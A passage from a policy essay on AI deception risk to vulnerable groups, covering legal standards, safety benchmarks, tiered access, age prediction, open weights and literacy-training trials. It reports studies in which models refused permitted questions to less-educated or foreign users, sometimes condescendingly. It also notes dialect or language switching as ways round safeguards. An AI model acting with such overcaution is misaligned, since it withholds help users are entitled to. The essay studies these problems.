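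The article prohibits exploitation but doesn't set a threshold for models, so it probably doesn't apply to a developer when a fraudster misuses its general voice model. The Commission says that a system that accidentally disadvantages poor people because of biased training data doesn't automatically exploit them. A provider does exploit them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but fails to correct it. If courts extended this reasoning to deception, a developer that tested its model on pensioners and ignored a bad result would be worse off than one that never ran the test. A threshold that required the test would remove this incentive not to run it.

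### What tests of AI models have found

Two groups of researchers have tested whether models that look safe for people in general are also safe for particular users. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, studied advice on health and personal finance. They used Reddit posts to write 48 questions that anybody might ask, for example about managing debt, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also recruited people with postgraduate degrees and experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each with 14 details such as income and debts. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as illness, isolation, debt and poor technical skills.

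Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and again with a client's profile. For the generic user, the answers averaged about 5, which the researchers label "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The drop appeared for all three models and in both subjects. Answers for clients of low vulnerability scored between 5 and 6. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell by about a point and the score for financial advice hardly changed.

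The researchers also checked whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five personal details to each question. With these details, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. Scores did not differ significantly between the details that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists were nearly the same.

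No human experts checked o3's ratings, which Kempermann and colleagues call a fundamental limitation. A model that reads about a client's debts and illness may mark an answer down just because the profile sounds alarming. Scores for low-vulnerability clients held steady or rose, so o3 did not mark down every answer that came with a profile, but this doesn't show that it marked down the right answers by the right amount. The direction of the result is believable, but the two-point figure should not be used to set a threshold.

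The experiment is also weaker evidence about verification than its title might suggest. In the risk sum, advice to invest one's savings is worse for a client with large debts mainly because the loss, *L*, is larger. He may be able to check the advice as well as anyone else. None of the answers came from a fraudster, and the person at risk was always the user.

The other test is U-SafeBench, which In, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*. They define a response as unsafe for a specific user if it is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group. A model has "user-specific safety" if it recognises such cases and refuses to answer. For example, it should not tell a user with depression how much of a sleeping drug is dangerous, though it may tell most other people.

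The benchmark has 157 user profiles, consisting of medical conditions and criminal records, and 1,507 requests that would be harmful coming from a user with a given profile. The researchers gave the model each request along with the user's profile and counted refusals. On average, 18 models refused 18.6% of the harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%, and GPT-4o mini refused only 7.4%. For comparison, the researchers cite a score of 99.18% for GPT-4 on a test of general safety. The models did worst on requests that endangered a user's physical health, refusing about one in ten.

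An AI judge also scored the answers in U-SafeBench, but it only had to decide whether a model had refused, and it agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 sampled answers. These figures are therefore more reliable than the ratings in *Safe for Whom?*. But they are older, covering 18 models from 2024 or before, and don't show how current models behave. U-SafeBench also has no profiles for people who read poorly or speak a low-resource language. Both tests support the claim that a good average score can hide a bad result for an identifiable group. It would take different experiments to show whether this happens with deception, and whether that group is the one least able to check.

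### Where the rule stops

Any vulnerable group includes some people who are more vulnerable than the rest. Almost any product seriously harms someone, so without a limit on how finely groups can be divided, the rule would prohibit telephones as well as voice models.

The FTC addressed this problem in a 1963 case quoted in its 1983 statement. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who sells it in America is not legally deceiving anyone. A claim doesn't become deceptive just because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it. But misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. The FTC gives no percentage for either group.

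European courts use the average member of the vulnerable group as their standard, and they expect some common sense even from that person. Ondrejová cites a Court of Justice ruling in which the court assumed that a vulnerable consumer knows eating apples won't remove all need for a doctor. The EPA applies a fixed factor and guards only against "appreciable" risk; it does not search for the most sensitive person. In radiation protection, the representative person is typical of the highly exposed group, not its most extreme member.

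A developer could follow the same pattern by setting a minimum size for each group on its list and testing typical members. This answers the objection, but each group's result is still an average. "People over 70" includes both a retired judge whose son runs a bank and a widower with no credit on his phone, and the group's average may look fine. Smaller groups would separate the two men but require many more participants. So in practice the rule would protect a few broad groups, which falls short of its supporters' principle.

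Lists of groups also may not be the right tool. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* notes that consumer vulnerability has no globally accepted definition, and describes the traditional method of treating certain classes of people as inherently vulnerable. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2021) reject that method for digital markets, arguing that everyone is vulnerable there because companies hold the data and design the websites on which consumers have to make decisions. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, takes a more cautious position in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026). It sees no need to fundamentally revise the average-consumer standard, but suggests that the law could spell out how situations and systems make people vulnerable.

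If Helberger and colleagues are right, a list of vulnerable groups leaves out the competent adult whom a caller wakes at three in the morning. Developers could partly solve this by testing situations as well as groups. They could randomly assign some members of an ordinary panel to a short deadline, a second language or a room without internet access, and compare how many people in each condition fall for a simulated scam. This would measure the effect of losing time, fluency or tools without labeling any group gullible. Some groups would still have to stay on the list, because the test can't reproduce childhood or dementia.

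### Whether deception has a dose

Dividing a dose by ten makes sense because toxicologists can measure the dose and because more of a poison usually does more harm. Deception has no obvious unit. A developer could count messages or minutes of conversation, but a second call from a fraudster may make the target more suspicious. Unlike poisons, fraudsters also look for people who pay and change their scripts when those people stop paying, so a response curve from a laboratory may be out of date within months.

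This weakens the analogy with chemicals, but the rule requires only a comparison between groups, not a full curve. Researchers can expose each group to the same simulated scam, with and without the model's help, and see where that help raises the scam's success rate most. Because fraudsters choose their victims, harm to the most exposed group will grow as they find it, which is another reason to give that group more weight.

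Where developers have no data on a group, they could copy the EPA and use a default factor. Suppose the threshold is a rise of 3 percentage points in the probability of being deceived, and a model raises it by 0.5 points on an ordinary panel. With a factor of ten, the developer would assume the rise could be 5 points in some group and add safeguards. The factor is hard to choose. A factor of ten would hold back many harmless models if groups differ by a factor of only 1.5, and would protect too few people if they differ by a factor of 50. As under the 1996 law, a regulator could let a developer use a smaller factor once it has tested the groups in question, which would give developers a reason to run the tests.

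Courts decide without such measurements. Ondrejová explains that the average consumer is a legal construct, so judges decide what that consumer would notice and need not ask how many real people a practice misled. The Municipal Court in Prague, for example, takes the surprising view that online shoppers are more cautious than people in ordinary shops. A regulator could set AI thresholds this way, but it would rely on intuitions about other people's gullibility, which research on the third-person effect gives good reason to distrust.

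### Who bears the cost

If a developer delays a model to protect one group, everyone has to wait, including that group, who may have more to gain than most. A voice assistant can be a great help to someone who reads badly, and a translation tool could help a man talk to bank staff who don't speak his language. A rule based only on added harm ignores these benefits, so a developer following it could keep a product from people it would have left better off.

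U-SafeBench gives some idea of the trade-off when the audience is the user. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. GPT-4o mini, which refused almost nothing, fulfilled 91.8% of the harmless requests, against 64.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused nearly half of the harmful ones. But refusing more harmful requests didn't always mean refusing more harmless ones. When In and colleagues had the models write down what a given user should not receive before answering, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals of harmful requests rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, and it also fulfilled slightly more of the harmless ones. Some of the refusals that the benchmark rewards are debatable, such as declining to order beer for an adult with an alcohol disorder, which many people would call paternalistic.

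Claude could be strict with some users and helpful to others because the researchers had told it who was asking. A voice-cloning model has no information about the father. The audiobook narrator and the fraudster both ask it to copy the voice in a recording, so any restriction applies to both. If the narrator has to prove his identity and show that the speaker agreed, he loses a few minutes, but if the developer withholds the model, he loses all of its benefits.

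## The case for one model with safeguards that vary by setting

Developers could keep one standard of acceptable harm for everybody and vary the safeguards by product, language, place, time or user, so that every setting meets the standard. For example, an identity check takes the narrator a few minutes and may stop the fraudster, while a student who wants a recipe translated needs no check.

Suppose the standard allows a voice model to add $1 of fraud losses per person per year. Without safeguards, the model would add $2 in a country where banks hold suspicious transfers for a day, and $10 in a country where they pay out at once. The developer needs safeguards that prevent half of the added losses in the first country and 90% in the second, so that the model adds the same $1 per person in both. If the standard itself varied, a developer might accept the full $10 in the second country because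 fraud is common there anyway, and people there would get less protection because they already had little.

If this approach works, it protects the father with no one to call without keeping the model from people who could cope with it. But someone has to work out which safeguards each setting needs, and those safeguards have to take effect there.

### Limiting access

OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, a model that copies a voice from a short recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, from 2024, describes two levels of access. Since November 2023, outside developers had been able to use six preset voices recorded by professional actors. In March 2024, OpenAI previewed custom voices, but only with a small group of trusted partners, and it described the same arrangement when it published this account later that year. A preset voice can read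 a blog post aloud but can't imitate a specific person, such as someone's daughter. The restriction therefore withheld the voice copying that the scam depends on while leaving many honest uses available. It did restrict some honest uses, such as recreating a voice that a patient has lost.

Anthropic varies its safeguards according to what users can prove about themselves. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access for security professionals, whereas the generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

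Strict filters also catch harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledged when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that triggered in under 5% of sessions. In August it cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says that the safeguards are as strong as before, which may well be true, but the number of blocked requests falls whether a filter becomes more accurate or more lenient. An outsider would have to see the harmful requests that got through to know which had happened.

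Anthropic's tiers cover hacking and biology, where most honest users of the restricted abilities work for organisations with a record that can be checked. Verifying users is harder for a voice-cloning service, because almost anyone might have an honest reason to copy a voice.

### Time, place and language

Elections give developers a reason to tighten rules temporarily. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that a request for an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting now produces a cartoon-like drawing instead of a realistic picture. The company also bans political ads on its platform and the mass production of messages for or against a candidate. Election dates are public, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess anything about the user. The cartoon style is part of the picture, so it also protects people who receive the picture third-hand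 on a messaging app, whom few other safeguards reach.

OpenAI offers its best help with checking in only some countries. ChatGPT shows live vote counts from the Associated Press for elections in the United States and Brazil, but it provides voting information compiled with election officials only in the United States. Voters elsewhere get ordinary web search with links to sources. Such features need local partners, which are scarce in countries with weak newsrooms and election offices. If a developer builds safeguards wherever that is easiest, people who already have good ways to check will get the most help.

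Developers can also set different rules by country. Adults proving their age to ChatGPT may need a selfie or an identity document, depending on the country, and in Italy possibly both, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. A developer could likewise switch off voice cloning or face copying for accounts in one country. This would make it harder for schoolchildren there to fake videos of their classmates, but it would do little to protect a pensioner there from a fraudster calling from abroad.

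It is hard to hold a language back until someone has tested the model in it, because models learn many languages that nobody set out to release. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 listed 187 languages that it supported, and a language-identification check confirmed 134. Claude Opus 4.6 also listed 187, of which 140 passed the check, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite listed only 18. A developer that tests a model like GPT-5.4 in 20 languages is therefore releasing it in about a hundred others, unless the developer makes the model decline to answer in them. Declining would shut out honest users whose languages have few other tools.

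Testers can also mistake incompetence for safety. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) sorted small models' harmless answers by why they were harmless. In English, 70.1% were refusals. In six other languages the share was between 23.3% and 60.8%, and more answers than in English were harmless only because the model had failed to produce anything usable. A model that writes a language badly may pass a scam test in that language, and a later version with better grammar may write the scam. So testers should count refusals as well as harmful answers.

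They should also compare languages question by question. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), four models showed no detectable difference in overall accuracy between Persian and English. Yet up to a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong when the language changed, so a speaker of one language could get a false answer to a question the model answered correctly in the other.

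### What a developer can know about the audience

Fitting safeguards to people requires information about them, and age is the trait for which some error rates exist. ChatGPT predicts a user's age from signals such as the topics they raise, the time of day they log on and how long the account has existed. Constantin reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that since August 2026, OpenAI has been moving every user it identifies as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply it has feelings.

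OpenAI concedes that its age prediction is not perfect but gives no error rate. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. The 12% figure dates from OpenAI's preparations for an adult mode, which it has since postponed, so the rate may have changed.

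The opposite error has put some adults in the teen version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Suppose ChatGPT also has 900 million adult users and wrongly classes 2% of them as minors. The teen version then contains 18 million adults and the 88 million minors the system catches, so about one in six accounts there belongs to an adult. At an error rate of 10%, adults would outnumber minors there, 90 million to 88 million, even though the system would correctly classify 90% of adults and 88% of minors. For a rarer trait, such as dementia, false positives would outnumber true positives at a much lower error rate.

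OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that an adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error with a selfie. OpenAI called its age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" and judged them worthwhile, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. People can prove their age, but no selfie or passport shows whether they read well or can reach their bank by phone.

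Predicting age from speech is unreliable too. In one experiment in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), Gemini misclassified children as over 18 in 9.5% of 84 attempts. Three models given text had error rates from about 1% to 74%, depending on the model and the task. A developer therefore can't assume that one system's error rate applies to another.

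Even a correct prediction doesn't help if the safeguard that relies on it fails. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) described a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and talked about harming herself. OpenAI had promised to alert parents when a child might be in serious danger, but Fowler's team got no alert, even after an hour of such conversation in further tests.

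All these predictions are about the user. In the cloned-voice call, the user is the fraudster, and he may look like a very safe customer, an adult with a paid account who writes fluent English from a country with good banks. A safeguard that relaxes for people who seem able to look after themselves would relax for him. To protect third parties, a developer has to judge by what the user asks for, such as a copy of someone else's voice, and by signs of fraud in how he uses it. OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release makes some sense here, since many of those signs appear only in use.

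### Models that adapt to the person asking

A model may also treat users differently without anyone having designed it to. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put 1,817 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. Of these, 1,000 came from science exams and 817 concerned common misconceptions. The researchers placed a short biography of the supposed user before each question and compared the answers with those to the bare question. In one of their experiments, the models answered these shares of the science questions correctly:

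| Supposed user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, well educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, well educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, little education | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, little education | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude's score fell by 26 points for the Iranian with little education, far more than nationality and schooling lowered it separately. GPT-4's score hardly changed here, although it fell by two to three points for less educated users in another set of biographies. Llama scored lower with every biography, including the well-educated American's, so the extra text itself may have caused much of the drop.

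Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. It would not tell one such user when ovulation occurs, but it told the others. In another refusal, it described the terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers read its refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of them. They concede that their biographies were caricatures, which may exaggerate the results, and that few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way.

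U-SafeBench, described in the previous section, gives a model a higher score for refusing when a user's profile suggests danger. Claude 3 Opus similarly withheld textbook facts here from people who might have had few other places to look them up. A developer who tells a model to be careful with vulnerable users could easily cause more refusals like these.

In 2026, MIT News' *Study* described the result as being about "leading AI models", but all three models are from 2024 or earlier. Later experiments used different questions as well as different models. On the whole, they suggest that newer models refuse less but still serve some groups worse.

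*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found fewer unjustified refusals in newer model families, although Google's Gemma models had worsened. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 2% of medical questions in Zulu and none in English, whereas GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open-weight models to complete sentences on sensitive subjects. Qwen 3 never refused. Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White, mostly through evasions such as asking for the full prompt. It gave 630 evasive answers to the man who said he was Black, but 116 when the request was in African American dialect without a biography. Leaving out the biography probably explains most of the drop, because standard English without a biography produced 95 evasions. Haq and Saldías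 instead conclude that dialect gets past the model's safeguards.

Answers still differ in quality between users. All four models in *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) gave simpler explanations when the prompt described the student as low-income, in both Indian and American settings. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models requests in more and less fluent English. They rated each request from 1 to 4 on aspects of writing such as content, vocabulary and spelling. Each extra point on one aspect was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Going from the lowest to the highest rating on one aspect would therefore correspond to a difference of 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with about 0.21 for a model ten times larger. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with human raters' scores.

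*PersonaCUABench* (2026), in which nine models operated a computer for simulated users, also found worse results for older people. Average task completion was 0.504 for experts and 0.402 for seniors. These gaps may come from how people phrase requests rather than from any inference about who they are. If so, a developer could narrow them by having the model ask users what they mean, without classifying anyone.

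### Open weights

None of these safeguards holds once a developer releases a model's weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model without the age checks, election rules and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing. So it seems a developer must base the release decision on the most exposed audience the model will reach. In the example of the two countries, losses would return to $2 and $10, so a $1 standard would rule out releasing the weights.

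The inference depends on applying the standard to each setting separately, as this approach does. Suppose losses without safeguards were $0.50 in the first country and $10 in the second, and 99% of people lived in the first. The average loss would be about $0.60, and the release would pass a rule based on the average. It might not pass for long, because fraudsters would soon make more of their calls to the second country.

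Marginal risk limits the inference further. If an equally good voice model is already free to download, another adds very little harm, even for the most exposed audience. The developer would have to show that the existing model is as good in that audience's language, since a model that speaks convincing English may speak Zulu poorly.

It is also hard to say whom a model "will reach". One that speaks poor Zulu won't deceive many Zulu speakers today, but if its weights are open, anybody can train it on more Zulu, and the developer can't recall them. Defences that the developer never controlled, such as a bank's delay on suspicious transfers, will survive the release. A careful version of the inference would therefore have the developer estimate the added harm in the most exposed audience that the model, or a modified copy, could plausibly reach. The estimate should include the defences this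 audience already has and leave out any that the developer only hopes for.

### Whether misuse moves elsewhere

A fraudster who meets a refusal can try another company's model. According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI is risk testing Voice Engine but the risks are clear*, criminals were already imitating children's voices to get money from parents while OpenAI was restricting Voice Engine in 2024. OpenAI's restraint didn't end this kind of fraud, but the example doesn't show that anyone switched models after a refusal, because those criminals may never have tried to use OpenAI's tool.

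How much a safeguard achieves depends on how much of the blocked misuse moves to other models. Suppose a company blocks 90% of fraudulent requests, and two-thirds of the blocked fraudsters find an equally good voice model elsewhere. Fraud that would have used the company's model then falls by 30%. It falls further if the substitute sounds worse, because fewer people will believe it.

If every developer drops its safeguards because fraudsters can use other models, no model will have safeguards. A shared minimum standard would prevent this among companies that host their own models, but it would not restrict models whose weights are already public.

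People can also move their misuse between settings of the same product. A teenager can open a new account and claim to be 30. A fraudster whose request fails in English can try it in a language where the model refuses less, then translate the result. Safeguards should therefore differ only where moving between settings is hard. They could differ for Mythos, because users have to apply for access and Anthropic can turn them down, but not by language, because a user can switch languages in a second.

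## The case for improving people's ability to check

The safeguards described so far restrict the model or its user, and leave the father as easy to deceive as before. Some researchers believe people's capacity to verify can be improved, and would rather start by strengthening it where it is weak. If that takes time, the developer can delay the release until people are better prepared.

### Adaptation and the time it needs

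*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reducing harm. Developers and regulators can control which capabilities exist and who gets them, or society can adapt by reducing the expected harm from capabilities people already have. Bernardi and colleagues think control will become less feasible because the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

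Bernardi and colleagues describe three kinds of adaptation. In the case of the cloned-voice call, each would lower a different term of the risk sum. Avoidance makes misuse harder or riskier, for example by prosecuting fraudsters, so fewer people get such calls (*n*). Defence makes the attempt fail, for example because the father has learned to ring back (*Δp*). Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example when a bank recovers the money (*L*). Adaptation therefore involves much more than teaching potential victims. Bernardi and colleagues compare it to road safety, where pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and public campaigns, not just because pedestrians took more care.

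They recommend staged release, in which a developer makes a model available to more people in steps, to give society time. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the gap between when a leading model first has a dangerous capability and when almost anyone can get it. She thinks keeping a fixed capability away from bad actors forever would require increasingly intrusive controls and would still fail, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner's examples are hacking and biological weapons, not deception, and she warns that the buffer may be too short.

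Under her argument, a developer whose model reached a deception threshold would hold it back for a limited time while schools, banks and telephone companies prepared. Much of the buffer has already gone for voice cloning, since criminals were imitating children's voices by 2024. A delay would help only if the new model were clearly better than what fraudsters already have.

### Google DeepMind's "social defenses"

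Google DeepMind already relies on part of this reasoning. For each dangerous capability, its framework recommends how strongly developers should protect a model's weights against theft, from level 2+ to level 4. For harmful manipulation, the company recommends 2+ and argues against anything that would greatly reduce innovation, because of the social defences mentioned earlier and because the harm would develop relatively slowly. It argues similarly for hacking, where it expects automated cyber-defence and social adaptation to help if someone steals a model. For weapons, by contrast, it argues that defences against some of them are hard to build, so a leak could be highly damaging.

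Google DeepMind doesn't name the social defences against manipulation or the places that have them. If it means things like newsrooms that investigate rumours and banks that hold suspicious transfers, its reasoning is strong only where these exist. Because a thief can use stolen weights anywhere, the argument for moderate security depends on adequate defences wherever the model could do severe harm, not only in the company's home country. Where defences are weak, the company should recommend stricter security or help strengthen them.

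The two reasons also fit propaganda better than fraud. Journalists have weeks to notice a campaign large enough to swing an election, while the father has an hour to notice the fraud and nobody else hears the call.

### Trials of literacy training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, lists media literacy programmes as one way to make society more resilient to AI-generated content. It calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Some trials have tested literacy training, although most of them used ordinary news headlines. The table gives the results of five experiments on discernment, three of them from one study.

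| Place | Participants | Training | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online | 4,907 adults | written tips | +0.15 points on a four-point scale | +0.05 points after about three weeks |
| India, online | 3,273 adults, 76% of them graduates | written tips | +0.06 points | no measurable effect some weeks later |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, in person | 3,744 adults, 6% of them graduates | tips | no measurable effect | no measurable effect some weeks later |
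| Gaya, India, in person | 1,224 adults with their own phones | one home visit of up to an hour | no test of new stories | no average effect after two weeks |
| Rural Bihar, India, in person | 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 | four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks | +0.32 standard deviations | +0.26 standard deviations after four months |

The first three rows come from *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), which tested versions of the tips that Facebook had shown to users in 14 countries, such as being sceptical of headlines that make shocking claims. Participants rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 4. In the American control group, mainstream headlines scored about 0.55 points higher than false ones, and the tips widened this gap to about 0.70. The share of people who thought a false headline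 was accurate fell from 32% to 24%.

In Uttar Pradesh, interviewers went to people's homes in a largely rural area and read the headlines aloud, because many participants could not read well. Only 11% of these participants used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the Indian online sample, so most had little practice in judging online news. The tips may also have been hard to follow. Even in the educated online sample, only 28% answered all the questions about the tips correctly, compared with 66% in the United States. The tips had no detectable effect in these villages, but the difference in discernment between the two Indian samples was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that tips work worse in villages.

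For *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan (2021) sent interviewers to homes in Gaya, a city in Bihar, during the 2019 election. They showed people how to trace the origin of a picture and use a fact-checking site, and went through four false political stories with them. A control group learned about plastic pollution. Two weeks later, the trained group was no better on average than the control group at recognising false stories. Trained supporters of the ruling BJP had become worse at spotting those that favoured their party, while other trained people had improved.

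However, participants had little room to improve. They correctly identified an average of 9.9 of the 12 false stories, according to the working paper, Badrinathan (2020). Only a fifth of the households that interviewers approached had anyone eligible to take part, which required, among other things, having one's own phone with WhatsApp. The trial therefore excluded the people with the fewest tools for checking.

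In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) later tested a much more intensive programme in the same state. They randomly assigned 583 villages to classes on misinformation or, as a control, on conversational English. The misinformation classes covered biases, judging sources and talking to relatives who share false claims, with examples about health. Students in this group became better at telling true health claims from false ones, although only two of the eight claims in the test had come up in class. The researchers estimate that the programme moved a typical student from the 50th to the 61st percentile.

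Four months after the classes, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the students. Most of the effect remained, and trained students were also better at judging political stories (by 0.31 standard deviations), a subject the classes had deliberately avoided. Their parents, who had not attended, had improved at judging health claims by 0.27 standard deviations. This suggests that classes in schools may also help adults who left school long ago, like the father on the telephone.

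The Bihar programme is good evidence that training can raise discernment among people with little schooling and few tools, but it doesn't show which part of the training worked. Its participants were younger than those in the Gaya trial, its subject was less political and its teaching lasted longer. Amar and colleagues also hired the teachers for the two courses separately, so some of the effect may come from better teachers. They caution that ordinary public schools might not match these results, because the programme had outside teachers, well-equipped libraries and the backing of a trusted government agency.

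In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) also found no evidence that a newer method, an online game about how misinformation works, made players better at telling true Indian headlines from false ones.

All these trials measure how people judge claims when a researcher asks them to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, the 40-country meta-analysis, suggests working on people's motivation instead of their skills, for example by prompting them to think critically. This bears on fraud too, because a fraudster does not ask his victim to judge whether the call is real. The father may know that software can copy a voice and still not think of it when he hears what sounds like his daughter crying.

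### Training people to recognise AI-generated images

Newer trials have used AI-generated content. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of short training among 1,200 Americans. Some participants read about common errors in AI-generated images, some also saw examples, and others played a game, practised with feedback or learned how the software works. The training improved participants' ability to recognise fake images by up to 13 percentage points without changing their trust in real ones.

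In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson and then judged 40 more. Accuracy rose by 9 points from 72% (95% confidence interval: 2.7 to 15.4 points). Since every analyst took the lesson, practice may explain some of the gain. Before the lesson, the analysts misjudged more than a quarter of the images even with unlimited time.

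The analysts learned to look for signs such as malformed hands, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows. The experiment took place in 2024, and these lessons lose value as image generators stop making such mistakes. They could even do harm, because someone who has learned that fake pictures have strange hands may trust a fake with normal ones. Similarly, teaching the father to listen for a robotic tone would help only until cloned voices no longer have one, while calling his daughter back works however good the clone is.

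But however much the second father learned about voice cloning, he would still have nobody to call, because his daughter is at sea. None of the trials above gave people more time or someone to call, and none measured whether people lost less money to fraud.

### When training makes people doubt the truth

Training can also make people doubt things that are true. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* explains how this might happen. People normally assume that others are telling the truth. If a lesson only weakens that assumption, they will catch more lies but also reject more true statements.

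Several trials have found that teaching people to spot false content can also make them doubt true content. In the American experiment by Guess and colleagues, the tips lowered ratings of mainstream headlines by 0.05 points, about a quarter of the drop for false ones. In the Indian online sample, ratings of mainstream headlines fell by just over half as much as ratings of false ones. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment with portraits in which training raised accuracy on artificial faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

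Even a small loss of trust in true news can outweigh the gain if people see far more true news than false. Guess and colleagues checked this with records of what Americans read online. They estimated that with the tips, people would correctly judge 64.6% of the stories they encounter, compared with 62.9% without them. The tips still helped, but by less than two percentage points, which is much less impressive than the 26.5% improvement in discernment the researchers report for them.

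In Bihar, students also became slightly more doubtful of true claims, but this effect had disappeared four months later. Amar and colleagues consider it a reasonable tradeoff in a place where people had trusted nearly everything, including news outlets that broadcast fabricated footage. They may be right about news, but the tradeoff is more worrying for health advice, where a person who doubts a true warning can become seriously ill.

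The side effect can sometimes be avoided. Besides the trial by Geissler and colleagues, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reports on Hungarians who took part in a programme that cast them as their family's expert. Four weeks later, they believed less false political news and just as much true news. Their overall discernment improved only slightly, and one of the study's statistical tests favoured no improvement by about four to one. Among the analysts studied by Kamali and colleagues, most of the gain came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points. Evaluations of training programmes should therefore report results for true and false items separately.

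### Speed, burden and cost

The classes in Bihar took 14 weeks, after months of preparation, and reached about 6,800 students in a state of 127 million people, while developers release new models every few months. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and note that measures against smoking took decades even after its dangers were widely understood. Adults are harder to reach than students. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites a review of community health literacy programmes that found only seven suitable studies among 1,117 articles.

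Slow training is still useful because some lessons continue to apply as models improve. A person who learns to ring back before paying doesn't need retraining when faked voices become more convincing. But a developer can't justify releasing a model today on the basis of training that people will have received in five years.

Another objection is that training makes potential victims responsible for preventing fraud. If the father pays a fraudster after taking a course, people can easily blame him for not applying it. He also has to stay alert every day, because the fraudster needs to fool him only once. This objection is strong against literacy campaigns but weaker against adaptation in general, because some measures work without any effort from the victim. For example, a bank that holds suspicious transfers for a day protects him even when he is tired, ill or frightened.

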